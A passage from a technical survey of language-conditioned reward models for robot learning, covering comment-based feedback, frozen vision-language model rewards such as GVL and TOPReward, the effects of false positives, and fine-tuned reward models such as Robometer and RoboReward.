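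### Choosing which attempt to show

In the 2024 version, the program picks attempts at random, and some of them reveal little about the user. Hirota and colleagues choose the trajectory Q with the highest mutual information between the comment l and the user's unknown reward weights ξ:

I(ξ; l | Q) = H(l | Q) − E[H(l | Q, ξ)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the program can't predict the comment. The second is small when the comment would be obvious to anyone who knew the user's preferences. A good query therefore has an answer that is clear to the user but that the program can't predict.

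To estimate these terms, the program needs a model of how people comment. Hirota and colleagues assume that the reward is linear and that its weight vector ξ and all the embeddings have a length of about 1. The dot product of two such vectors is greatest when they are equal, so the user's ideal trajectory has the embedding ξ. They model the probability of a comment as proportional to ψ · (ξ − φ), which measures how well the comment's embedding ψ points from the attempt's embedding φ toward the ideal.

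For example, suppose the user is equally likely to care only about distance, ξ = (1, 0), or only about speed, ξ = (0, 1), and can say either "farther" or "faster". The program could show an attempt very close to the pan at medium speed, with φ = (−1, 0). For the user who cares about distance, the gap is (2, 0), so the comment will certainly be "farther". For the user who cares about speed, the gap is (1, 1), so the two comments are equally likely. Hearing "faster" would show that the user cares about speed, and the expected information is 0.31 bits. An attempt that is both close and slow, at (−0.71, −0.71), is worse but gives only 0.13 bits, because either user might complain about either fault, so the worst attempt is not always the most informative one to show.

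The method uses the linear assumption only to choose queries. A neural network then learns the reward from the collected comments. In simulation, this worked better than using the linear model as the final reward, which fluctuated from one query to the next.

### Trials with simulated and real users

With simulated users, the reward model learned faster from comments than from choices between two attempts, and faster still when the program chose the queries. Hirota and colleagues also compared their method with two others that train several reward models and pick queries based on how much the models disagree. Their own method predicted the users' preferences best in both environments. It identified the best trajectory slightly faster than the other two in Meta-World and about as fast in Robosuite.

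The main study with people used the kitchen and the spoon. Ten participants answered 20 queries with comments and 20 with comparisons, and half of the participants started with comments. After every five queries, they rated the recorded attempt that the reward model ranked highest. Comments received survey scores 23.9% higher on average than comparisons, and the ratings over the whole session were also significantly better (p < 0.05).

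Answering a query with a comment, including typing it, took 11.3% less time than answering with a comparison. The saving is modest given that a comparison requires watching two attempts and a comment only one, so typing probably took up much of the time gained. Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time efficiency of comments, and one was satisfied with that of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, while six found comments convenient.

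The same people had just completed another study in which they typed comments to improve an attempt, which Hirota and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the results. Ratings for comments also dropped between the fifth and tenth queries. Yang and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small for a reliable average, or that people were more lenient early on.

A separate group of ten participants compared chosen queries with random ones. Chosen queries scored 8.31% higher on average in the survey, but the ratings of the resulting trajectories did not differ significantly. Only 32 recorded attempts were available for 20 queries, so the two methods must often have shown the same attempts. The simulations, by comparison, used 50 queries and hundreds of trajectories.

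In all these tests, the reward model only had to pick from recorded attempts. None of the tests involved training a robot on the learned reward, so no robot had the chance to find new behaviour that scores well but that the user dislikes.

### The features behind the sentences

Yang and colleagues say that training their architecture "does not require hand-designed features". This is true of the encoder's inputs, which are camera images, readings of the robot's own position and actions. But the researchers started from a short list of features to write the training sentences:

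| Environment | Features | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Robosuite | Height, speed, distance to bottle, distance to cube, success at lifting | 629 |
| Meta-World | Height, speed, distance to button | 660 |
| Real kitchen | Speed, distance to pan, success with spoon | 496 |

For Robosuite, GPT-3.5 paraphrased 40 handwritten sentences, such as "Move higher" and "Move nearer to the cube", to produce a set of 629. Five features that can each go up or down give ten meanings, so each meaning has about 63 sentences on average. A program then paired trajectories and attached sentences describing how the features changed between them.

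The researchers generated varied trajectories by training policies on randomly weighted combinations of the same features. The simulated users' rewards were also weighted combinations of these features, and the users' comments came from the same collection of sentences. The accuracy of 84.9% therefore shows that the encoder handles new trajectories and new wordings of familiar meanings, but not whether it can handle new meanings. Tien and colleagues state in their workshop paper that they want the embeddings to approximate the true features.

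The encoder may lose a quantity that isn't on the list, such as the tilt of the spoon. The alignment loss depends on the trajectories only through their dot products with sentence vectors. If no sentence mentions tilt, and tilt doesn't help to predict anything the sentences do mention, the encoder can discard it without increasing the loss. Some information about tilt may survive by accident, but nothing in the training ensures this. The workshop version partly guarded against this loss of information by training a second network to reconstruct the trajectory from its embedding. The later versions replaced this reconstruction loss with the length penalty.

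If the encoder has discarded tilt, a user who types "keep the spoon level" gets no warning. T5 returns a vector for any sentence, the program adds that vector to the embedding, and the reward function learns a preference for whatever the vector's direction represents. A robot with named features can at least detect that none of them explains the user's choices well.

A listed feature can still have its original weaknesses. Yang and colleagues define a trajectory's features as sums over its steps. Suppose the kitchen labels compare total distance to the pan. The attempt that crosses the pan and the one that stays to the side have the same average distance, so if they are equally long, the labels don't distinguish them. The encoder could represent the 20-centimetre margin, but training on these labels doesn't reward it for doing so.

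The kitchen list also includes the pan but not the stove. The papers' main example, "Move farther from the stove", can work if the pan is on the stove and T5 places the sentence close to sentences about the pan. Yang and colleagues say their model is limited to feedback about objects seen in pretraining, the stage that builds the shared space. They suggest using image annotations to generate sentences about every object in the scene.

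The method needs only triples, not a feature list. Someone watching two videos could describe any visible difference, even one nobody has a formula for. Hirota and colleagues propose starting with generated sentences, adding comparisons written by people and then paraphrasing both. The work would then be collecting descriptions that cover what users care about, instead of designing features. The researchers would also like to handle comments that mention several features at once, and vague ones such as "Be careful around that stove."

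### Asking people for reasons and criteria

Later methods use language differently. For *LaGEA (2025)*, the feedback sentence is a place in the shared space, and the robot earns a reward when its current camera image moves closer to it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues ask which of two attempts is better and why. Their method, ReCouPLe, splits each trajectory embedding into a part parallel to the vector of the stated reason and a part perpendicular to it:

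φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward is the dot product of φ with a task vector, so it also splits into two parts. Training makes the parallel part account for the preference. In the stricter version, training also penalizes any difference between the two attempts in the perpendicular part. For example, every preferred attempt in the kitchen might avoid the pan and also happen to take place with the light on. If the reason is "because it avoids the pan", the light should end up in the perpendicular part, where it can't account for the choice.

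One test used a simulation in which the larger object always had the same colour during training, then swapped the colours. Across all the tests, ReCouPLe was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when coincidental links like this one between size and colour changed. Policies trained on its learned rewards performed up to twice as well on new tasks as those trained with the alternatives. A reason such as "avoids collisions" has the same vector in every task, so the preference can carry over to new ones.

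Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, object that both approaches first have to learn a dedicated space and then merge everything into a single score. In their method, people compare two attempts on criteria they name themselves, such as speed or "formality of setup" for laying a table. One reward model takes a trajectory and the name of a criterion and returns a score for that criterion. Across four real and two simulated tasks, a policy trained on these scores did 38 percentage points better than methods using sparse rewards or overall preferences. Users can also change which criteria the robot favours without retraining it. The labels no longer depend on feature formulas, but the criteria used to train the policy still come from descriptions in the reward model's training data.

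## Using a pretrained model without further training

Models pretrained on captioned images and videos from the internet have learned from far more objects and activities than any robot dataset contains. A developer can use one of these models without further training, but must then find a way to get a reward score from a model that wasn't trained to produce one.

### One image and one sentence

CLIP, the starting point for VLC, turns images and sentences into vectors in the same space. The simplest reward from a frozen CLIP is the cosine similarity between the vector v of the current camera image and the vector u of a sentence describing the goal:

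r = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Suppose "a gripper holding a spoon" has the vector (1, 0), an image of the gripper holding the spoon has (0.8, 0.6), and an image of the spoon on its hook has (0.6, 0.8). The first image scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.6. The agent therefore earns a reward of 0.6 before it has done anything, and the formula doesn't specify which score counts as success.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, got a yes-or-no reward by comparing the goal with other sentences. If s is the image's similarity to the goal and sᵢ runs over its similarities to all the sentences, including the goal, then

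p = exp(s/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ),

and the reward is 1 if p is above a threshold. A smaller τ makes small differences count for more. With τ = 0.1 and one alternative, "a spoon hanging on a hook" at (0, 1), the first image gets p = 0.88 and the second 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. But p depends only on differences between similarities. An image of the spoon on the floor might have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, which also gives 0.88, although neither sentence is true.

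Baumli's team trained agents on this reward alone, in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. The true reward rose along with the CLIP reward, even though the CLIP reward was systematically inaccurate. On the phone, a description of the finished state ("Screenshot of [app] on Android") worked better than a command ("Open [app]"), probably because CLIP learned from image captions.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine directly as the reward to teach a simulated humanoid poses described in sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100% success, including the splits and the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect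 that CLIP couldn't distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing.

The result depended on the model and on how the simulation looked. Three smaller CLIP models failed to teach kneeling. With the simulator's original colours and camera, even the largest model reached a success rate of only 36%. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and adding a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

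All these goals are visible in one image, unlike an instruction to avoid the pan on the way to the spoon.

### One vector for a whole video

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang et al., 2023) replaces CLIP with S3D, a model trained on captioned clips of people doing everyday activities. It reduces a 128-frame attempt to 32 frames, which S3D turns into one vector. The reward is the dot product of this vector and the sentence's vector, and the agent receives it once, at the end of the attempt.

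Unlike a single image, RoboCLIP's vector can represent movement. A frozen CLIP given only the last frame produced a score that was useless for training. The last frame was enough for PixL2R, but that network had been trained on the same tasks. RoboCLIP's vector still omits events that fall between the sampled frames, and a single reward for 128 steps doesn't indicate which steps helped.

On three Meta-World tasks, agents trained on this reward with descriptions such as "robot closing green drawer" earned more than twice the task reward of agents that imitated one demonstration. However, Sontakke and colleagues chose the best version of each agent using the true task reward, which a real user wouldn't have. In harder tasks, the robot sometimes approached the right object without finishing the task.

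### Percentages for shuffled frames

Larger VLMs can answer questions about many images at once. Ma, Hejna and colleagues use this ability in Generative Value Learning (GVL), which gives Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 frames of a video and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each. When the frames are in order, the model tends to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot does. The researchers suggest that this happens because the model learned from videos in chronological order, so it can base its answer on a frame's position alone.

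GVL therefore shuffles the frames, so that the model has to estimate progress from their content. It keeps only the first frame in place, because otherwise many videos would make as much sense in reverse, and the model couldn't distinguish opening a drawer from closing it. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also includes a warning that the robot may be unskilled and an instruction to give a negative percentage if a frame shows less progress than the first.

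The model writes its estimates one after another, so each can take the earlier ones into account. On one set of robot demonstrations, this gave an average VOC of 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the researchers asked about each frame separately. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, the median VOC was 0.12. Adding one example video with the correct percentages to the prompt raised the median to 0.37.

The model receives the trajectory as a set of still images, without their order or the movement between them. If the robot opens a drawer, closes it and opens it again, the frames from the two openings look the same. Ma and colleagues note that this makes repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring hard to judge by VOC. The estimates also depend on the complete video, so GVL in this form is better suited to sorting recordings than to rewarding an attempt in progress.

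One way to detect failures is to check whether the model's estimates put the shuffled frames back in order, and to treat a low value-order correlation (VOC) as a sign of failure. This was right 71% of the time on six simulated tasks, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded. A smooth movement to the wrong object could pass this test, because its frames are also easy to put in order.

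They also used GVL to weight the steps of human demonstrations, so that a real robot would learn most from the steps that raised the estimate. The table shows the success score for each task, out of 10, over ten trials.

| Task | VOC | Plain imitation | Weighted by GVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over banana | 0.73 | 5 | 7 |
| Fold dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 |
| Close laptop | 0.59 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Put bowl in rack | 0.57 | 6 | 7 |
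| Hand over pen | 0.43 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 7 | 4.67 |
| Open drawer | 0.09 | 6 | 4 |

Ten trials are too few to trust any single task's result, but only the two tasks with the lowest VOC got worse. In both, the overhead camera didn't show progress clearly. A builder could therefore measure VOC on a few demonstrations first and avoid GVL's weights on tasks where VOC is low.

### The probability of "True"

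GVL works much less well with open models. In *TOPReward* (2026), Chen, Harrison and colleagues cite *OpenGVL* (2025), a public benchmark on which open models fall far behind proprietary ones. They suspect that the open models understand the videos but are bad at writing accurate numbers in the required format, so their method doesn't require the model to write any.

TOPReward prompts the model with the video up to the present moment, followed by the statement that the robot in it completes the instruction and the question of whether that statement is true. The score is log p, where p is the probability that the model's next word is "True".

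Suppose p is 0.02 at the start of a successful attempt, 0.1 in the middle and 0.6 at the end. The scores are −3.9, −2.3 and −0.5. To plot progress, the researchers rescale each attempt so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1, which gives 0, 0.47 and 1. A failed attempt with probabilities of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.03 gives the same three numbers, because its probabilities grow by the same factors. Rescaling therefore removes the information that separates success from failure, which the raw score keeps. Rescaling also requires the complete video, while the raw score can be computed before the attempt ends.

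The model receives the frames in order, so it can use movement as well as the final state. But the score doesn't show which part of an instruction the agent has yet to complete. Chen, Harrison and their colleagues also expect noisy scores when success depends on small objects or precise alignment.

With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward reached a VOC of 0.94 on 497 successful attempts from four robot platforms, while GVL reached 0.32 with the same model. Because a model can achieve a high VOC by tracking only elapsed time, TOPReward was also tested on 150 successful videos paired with instructions from other tasks. The mismatch lowered its average score from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a drop in probability from about 0.19 to 0.006. In a separate test with 129 failures, a score that combined TOPReward with a direct yes-or-no question ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly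 chosen failure 94% of the time.

TOPReward also weighted demonstrations by its scores, as GVL's developers had done. This improved on plain imitation in all six real tasks. For putting a doll in a box, for example, the result rose from 7 to 10 out of 10.

TOPReward is sensitive to the format of the prompt. Adding the markers that chat systems place around a user's message cut Qwen3-VL-8B's average VOC from 0.95 to 0.50. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Pro requires such markers, which may be why TOPReward did worse than GVL on that model (0.43 against 0.57).

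### What a builder gains

None of these methods needs labelled robot attempts. A new task requires only a sentence describing it, and the model can score the first attempt. This is particularly useful early on, when there are no recordings to train an encoder on.

A builder can also replace the frozen model when a better one appears, though the scores don't always improve. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models of different capability ranked failed, partial and successful attempts. With more capable models, GVL's rankings improved slowly and TOPReward's got worse.

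### The right objects, the wrong action

Like an encoder trained with easy negative examples, a frozen model may respond only to the named object. Chen, Harrison and their colleagues tried a version of TOPReward that used the probability of the whole instruction instead of the probability of the word "True", and it worked less well. They suspect that if the instruction is to peel an apple, an apple anywhere in the video makes the word "apple" likely, so the score rises even if nobody peels the apple.

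*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tested similarity scores on altered pairs of trajectories and instructions. The researchers played trajectories backward, put "do not" in front of instructions, and swapped the order of two subtasks in either the trajectory or the text. The scores stayed high even though the trajectories no longer fulfilled the instructions. The models were versions of CLIP and a related video model. Unlike with a frozen model, the researchers had already fine-tuned them on game recordings, partly with altered pairs like these as negative examples.

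Newer VLMs can make a similar mistake by relying too heavily on the instruction. Memmel's team gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each step. The model wrote a program that rewarded the robot for how much the pixels changed from frame to frame.

The team also built a test of 54 attempts at 14 tasks that depend on details, such as weighing out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans or pressing the enter key, where success shows only as a small change on the screen. Kendall's tau was 0.27 for GVL and 0.24 for TOPReward. GVL used Gemini 3 Flash, and asking that model directly for progress scores gave about 0.44. GVL's shuffling was meant to correct the tendencies of a 2024 model, and here it may have hurt more than it helped.

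### What false positives do to an agent

A false positive is a high score for an attempt that doesn't fulfil the instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) reports one from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, which gave the top score of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel. It also reports a false negative from the same model, which gave only 2 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open.

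False positives do more damage than false negatives, which deprive the agent of some guidance. Because an agent seeks out reward, it repeats a mistake that the model rewards and explores less elsewhere. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tested this with a simulated reward model that was given the correct subgoals. Adding small one-time rewards of 0.1 at wrong locations lowered the agents' scores more than leaving out some of the correct rewards.

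The paper also measured the effect of real similarity scores in three games. All the agents used PPO, and higher numbers are better.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Latest frame with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
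| Latest frame with BiMI, plus exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

On average, the two similarity rewards left agents performing 49% and 41% worse than agents with only an exploration bonus, and in every game both did worse than no added reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received language rewards for falling off cliffs. False positives like this explain only part of the loss. In Crafter, a survival game, the fixed list of instructions also hurt performance because it had no instruction for responding to a zombie attack.

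BiMI, the paper's remedy, gives a reward only once per instruction, when the similarity passes a threshold set from known correct matches. It then subtracts the fraction of time steps on which the previous policy passed that threshold, so a fraction of 30% leaves a reward of 0.7. BiMI tripled the latest-frame model's score in Minigrid but lowered it in Crafter. The combination in the last row did much better than the exploration bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about as well in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter.

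Memmel's team measured the harm on a real robot arm. They told the robot to put the fruit in the bowl, but it kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. TOPReward gave high scores for both the cone and the banana, and after reinforcement learning the robot succeeded 5% of the time. This is a single task, but it shows a limit of TOPReward's own test with mismatched instructions. An instruction from another task may name objects that aren't in the video, which makes the mismatch easier to detect than a familiar action on the wrong object.

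A rising success rate doesn't rule out this kind of harm. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model fine-tuned on robot data. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. This can also happen with a frozen model, because training reinforces outcomes that score above average. Suppose 70% of attempts accomplish nothing and score 0.1, 15% open the wrong drawer and score 0.7, and 15% succeed and score 0.8. The average is about 0.3, so training makes both success and opening the wrong drawer more common, even though the model ranks them correctly.

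### Scores without a fixed scale

A pretrained model's scores may not share a scale across tasks, so a cosine similarity of 0.8 may mean success for one instruction and failure for another. RoboCLIP's scores were so small that switching to the true task reward sometimes destabilized training. TOPReward's log-probabilities have no lower limit and change with the wording of the prompt. A rule such as "stop when the score passes 0.8" requires a common scale, although ranking attempts at a single task does not.

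The usual solution is to set a strict threshold using labelled attempts. *VLAW* (2026) found that a VLM was too ready to answer "yes" when asked whether a robot had succeeded. It therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. The VLM was fine-tuned, but the same rule works with any model whose output probabilities are available. A strict threshold also rejects some real successes, but this is usually less harmful than accepting failures.

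If a wrong attempt scores as high as the right one, as with the ice cream cone, no threshold can separate them, so the input to the model has to change. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) keeps the model frozen and uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to search for a wording of the instruction that produces fewer false positives. Across a range of simulated tasks, policies trained with the improved wording did better than those trained with earlier frozen-model rewards. Memmel and colleagues instead have the VLM describe the video before it scores anything. After about 90 minutes of training with those scores, the robot picked up the banana every time.

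## Fine-tuning a vision-language model on many robots' trajectories

A frozen model can recognize both a banana and an ice cream cone and still give a robot a high score for picking up the wrong one. Fine-tuning on robot attempts teaches the model to judge whether a robot carried out the instruction. It can also give the scores a fixed meaning, with 0 for the start of a task and 1 for its completion. The main obstacle is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and training only on these does little to teach a model to give failed attempts low scores.

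Liang and colleagues designed Robometer around this problem. A program can label progress in a successful demonstration if we assume that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. In a failed attempt, progress may rise and fall several times, and labelling every frame by hand takes a lot of work. But a failed attempt is usually clearly worse than a successful one at the same task. Robometer therefore learns from both progress labels on demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of attempts.

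### A million trajectories

The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with some videos of people. About 42% come from Open X-Embodiment. Another 13% come from datasets that mix successes with failures, and simulators produced nearly three quarters of these. Each pairing of a video with a description counts as one trajectory, so one recording can count several times. For example, 34,098 long recordings of a two-armed mobile robot became 216,911 trajectories, because each subtask has its own description.

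Even the successful recordings need correction, because operators often keep recording after the robot has finished. If the spoon is off its hook after 80% of the video, an evenly rising label gives the finished task only 0.8. Liang and colleagues watched ten trajectories from each dataset, marked when the task ended and set one cutoff for the whole dataset, which took about two minutes each time. Frames after the cutoff get a label of 1. Where the end times varied too much, they used the dataset only for comparisons, which don't require knowing when the task ended.

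### Progress from one video, preference from two

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM with about 4 billion parameters. Like other transformers, it processes its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. Its output at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones.

Liang and colleagues insert a progress token after every frame of a video. Its output depends only on the instruction and the frames so far, so it can provide a reward while the attempt is still in progress. During training, a second video follows the first, and a single preference token comes after both. The preference token's output can depend on everything before it. The second video has no progress tokens because their output would also depend on the first video, and there is only one video to score when a robot is in use.

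Small networks turn the outputs at these tokens into three predictions, and training minimizes the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference.

For the progress loss, the target at frame t of an eight-frame demonstration is t/8. The model represents uncertainty by spreading its prediction over ten levels between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average level, weighted by probability. For example, if the camera doesn't show whether the gripper is holding the spoon, the model can put 60% of the probability near 0.3 and 40% near 0.8, which gives a reward of about 0.5.

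The success loss trains the model to predict at each frame whether the task is complete. It skips frames just before completion, which are often ambiguous.

The preference loss is −log P, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but Robometer processes both videos together instead of scoring each one separately. When Liang and colleagues tried the Bradley-Terry version, Kendall's tau on unfamiliar scenes was 0.33 instead of 0.64. The reward comes from the progress tokens, so the comparisons influence it only through the weights that all three predictions share.

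Both videos always have eight frames. If failed attempts usually ran until time was up, a model that received every frame could prefer the shorter video regardless of what happened in it. When Robometer scores an attempt in progress, the program selects frames from the attempt so far, always including the first and the latest. In a 20-second attempt, eight frames are almost 3 seconds apart, so a quick pass over the pan could happen between two of them.

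### Failures made from successes

Liang and colleagues build the training pairs in three ways:

- **Different outcomes.** Both videos show the same task, but one attempt went better. The worse one can be a failure without any progress labels.
- **Different tasks.** The instruction fits only one of the videos. The other one loses the comparison, and its progress target is 0 throughout. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so that the model can't rely on differences between datasets.
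- **Rewound video.** The program plays part of a demonstration backward, and the result loses to the original.

Robometer takes rewinding from ReWiND, the earlier model by Zhang and colleagues. The program picks a frame i and a number k, plays the video forward to frame i and then goes back k frames:

o₁, …, oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁, …, oᵢ₋ₖ.

The progress targets follow the frames, so for a ten-frame video of the arm fetching the spoon, with i = 6 and k = 3, they rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Robometer depends more on rewound videos than on the other two kinds of pair. Removing them lowered tau on unfamiliar scenes from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing the different-task pairs lowered it to 0.56 and removing the different-outcome pairs lowered it to 0.59.

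A rewound video can only show a successful attempt in reverse. When a spoon slips from a real gripper, it falls onto the stove, but a rewound video shows the gripper carrying the spoon back to its hook. Rewinding also never shows a robot picking up the wrong object.

*RoboReward* gets around the second limit by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A VLM describes a successful video, and a language model then writes instructions that the same video fulfils only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit because the robot moved the pepper, and "clean the pot on the stove" gets none. A final automatic check discards doubtful examples. The researchers also cut some successful videos short, so that the task is unfinished.

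It is less clear how well these artificial failures prepare a model for real ones. RoboReward's scores run from 1 to 5, and training the smaller model without the artificial failures raised its average error on the project's benchmark from 0.85 to 1.45. But much of that benchmark consists of human-checked examples made by the same procedure. On the 1,000 attempts from RoboArena, where robots succeeded or failed on their own, the error was 0.80 without artificial failures and 0.81 with them. The training set already contained real failures from that type of robot, so the artificial ones may have added little there.

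Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more directly in *SOLE-R1*. They created failures in a simulator by inserting random actions into demonstrations, which lets objects slip and fall realistically. When they removed these failures from the training data but kept the reversed videos, agents more often found behaviour that scored well without accomplishing the task.

### Results on unfamiliar scenes

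Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on their 976 attempts from three institutions, in scenes that none of the compared models had trained on. A table in the appendix lists only 571 attempts.

| Model | Robot training data | VOC | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 1 million trajectories | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer | RoboReward's 45,000 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward-4B | 45,000 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
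| RoboReward-8B | 45,000 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GVL | No fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | No fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| VLAC | 300,000 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ReWiND's network | 1 million | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.64 means that the model puts 82% of pairs in the right order, and 0.47 means about 74%. RoboReward can give only five scores, so ties are common. This version of tau counts a tie as neither right nor wrong, which pulls RoboReward's result toward 0.

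RoboReward-4B and the second version of Robometer started from the same VLM and used the same 45,000 examples. The gain from 0.50 to 0.55 therefore comes from the training method, and the further gain to 0.64 comes with the larger dataset. On RoboReward's benchmark, the second version of Robometer had an average error of 0.75, better than RoboReward-4B's 0.85 but worse than the 0.67 of RoboReward-8B, which is twice as large.

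Robometer's 0.64 is an average over six sets of recordings, in which a set of 24 attempts counts as much as one of 304. Results for individual sets range from 0.48 for a pair of small Koch arms to 0.87 for a low-cost arm called the SO-101.

### What the smaller network lacked

The comparison with ReWiND's network shows how much a large pretrained model contributes. ReWiND encodes each frame as a vector with DINOv2, a frozen image encoder, and encodes the instruction with a small frozen language model. It trains only the transformer that combines these vectors. Liang and colleagues enlarged this transformer to 500 million parameters and trained it on the same million trajectories, with both the progress and the preference loss. The enlarged network's tau of 0.01 is no better than guessing. They conclude that a pretrained VLM is essential for rewards that generalize.

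The result shows that training on a million trajectories does not guarantee that a network will learn the task. But the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of pretraining. Robometer has about eight times as many parameters. It also represents each frame with many tokens, while ReWiND uses a single DINOv2 vector, which may omit details such as whether the fingers have closed around a small object. ReWiND's encoders are also pretrained, but only Robometer's VLM had already learned to process images and text together.

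The enlarged network may also have been a poor version of ReWiND. Its tau on unseen tasks in the LIBERO simulator was −0.14, even though it had trained on other tasks in the same simulator, whereas a version of the original ReWiND trained on only 100 demonstrations ranked attempts at unseen Meta-World tasks well. Training Robometer's own network from random weights on the same data would be a cleaner test.

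### What the comparisons add

Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer with parts of its method left out. The last column gives the average final score of successful attempts minus the average for failed ones.

| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Preference loss added, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

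VOC hardly changes, because all three models give successful videos scores that rise as the video plays, but tau doubles. The progress-only model gives failures almost the same final score as successes, so an agent would earn little extra reward for succeeding. Most of the improvement comes from comparisons with rewound videos and with videos of other tasks, before the model has trained on any failed attempts.

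A breakdown in the appendix gives the progress-only model a lower average VOC of 0.81, because its VOC was only 0.20 on a set of 27 attempts by a two-armed robot. Its VOC was 0.89 or higher on the other five sets.

Even the full model separates success from failure by only about a third of the scale on average. To detect success automatically, a builder can use Robometer's separate success prediction instead of a threshold on progress.

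### Forty minutes on a real robot

For the main real-world test, Liang and colleagues used a robot arm controlled by π₀, a policy pretrained on many robot demonstrations. The task was to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. At first the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts. After 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, or about 40 minutes, it succeeded in 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's. These figures come from 20 trials each, so the difference between the two reward models is six successes.

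At each step in this test, the reward was the predicted progress minus 1, or just the predicted progress once the model detected success. A robot that hovers at a progress of 0.8 therefore receives −0.2 per step, so stalling lowers its total reward.

The reward model also decided when an attempt had succeeded and should end, so a false positive gave the agent a bonus for the wrong behaviour and cut the attempt short. RoboReward often gave its top score of 5 when the robot moved something other than the bowl. It reported success correctly 6 times and wrongly 45 times, while Robometer reported success 18 times, all correctly. RoboReward's training on altered instructions was meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but it was evidently not enough in a cluttered scene.

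In a two-stage task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward, which often gave the top score when the corn landed beside the pot. The robot then went on to the lid without having learned the first step.

Robometer can also rank predicted attempts. In one experiment, a video model generated six possible futures, and the robot carried out the actions from the one with the highest progress score. This raised its success rate at putting an ice cream cone on the pink plate, among plates of other colours, from 20% to 70%, measured over ten trials. The scores still depend on how the instruction is worded. In a coffee-making example, a short instruction led to flat or falling scores during a successful attempt, while a detailed one led to steadily rising scores.

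### Other inputs and outputs

Several other fine-tuned models use different inputs and predict different quantities. *Large Reward Models*, for instance, trains three separate models that evaluate one or two frames at a time.

| Model | Input besides the instruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Frames up to the present | Progress from 0 to 1 |
| RoboReward | Video of the whole attempt | One score from 1 to 5 |
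| Large Reward Models | Current frame, with the first or an earlier frame in some versions | Progress, completion, or which of two frames is closer to the goal |
| Robo-Dopamine | Several camera views and an image of the goal | Change in progress between two states |
| VLAC | Two frames | Change in progress from −1 to 1 |
| SOLE-R1 | First frame, recent frames and its own previous estimate | Written reasoning, then progress from −100 to 100 |

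ReWiND targets new tasks in a familiar setting and trains on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks. It still needs a person or another system to report success. Zhang and colleagues considered detecting success with a score threshold but rejected the idea because the range of scores varies between unseen tasks. A scale that is fixed in training may therefore not hold on new tasks.

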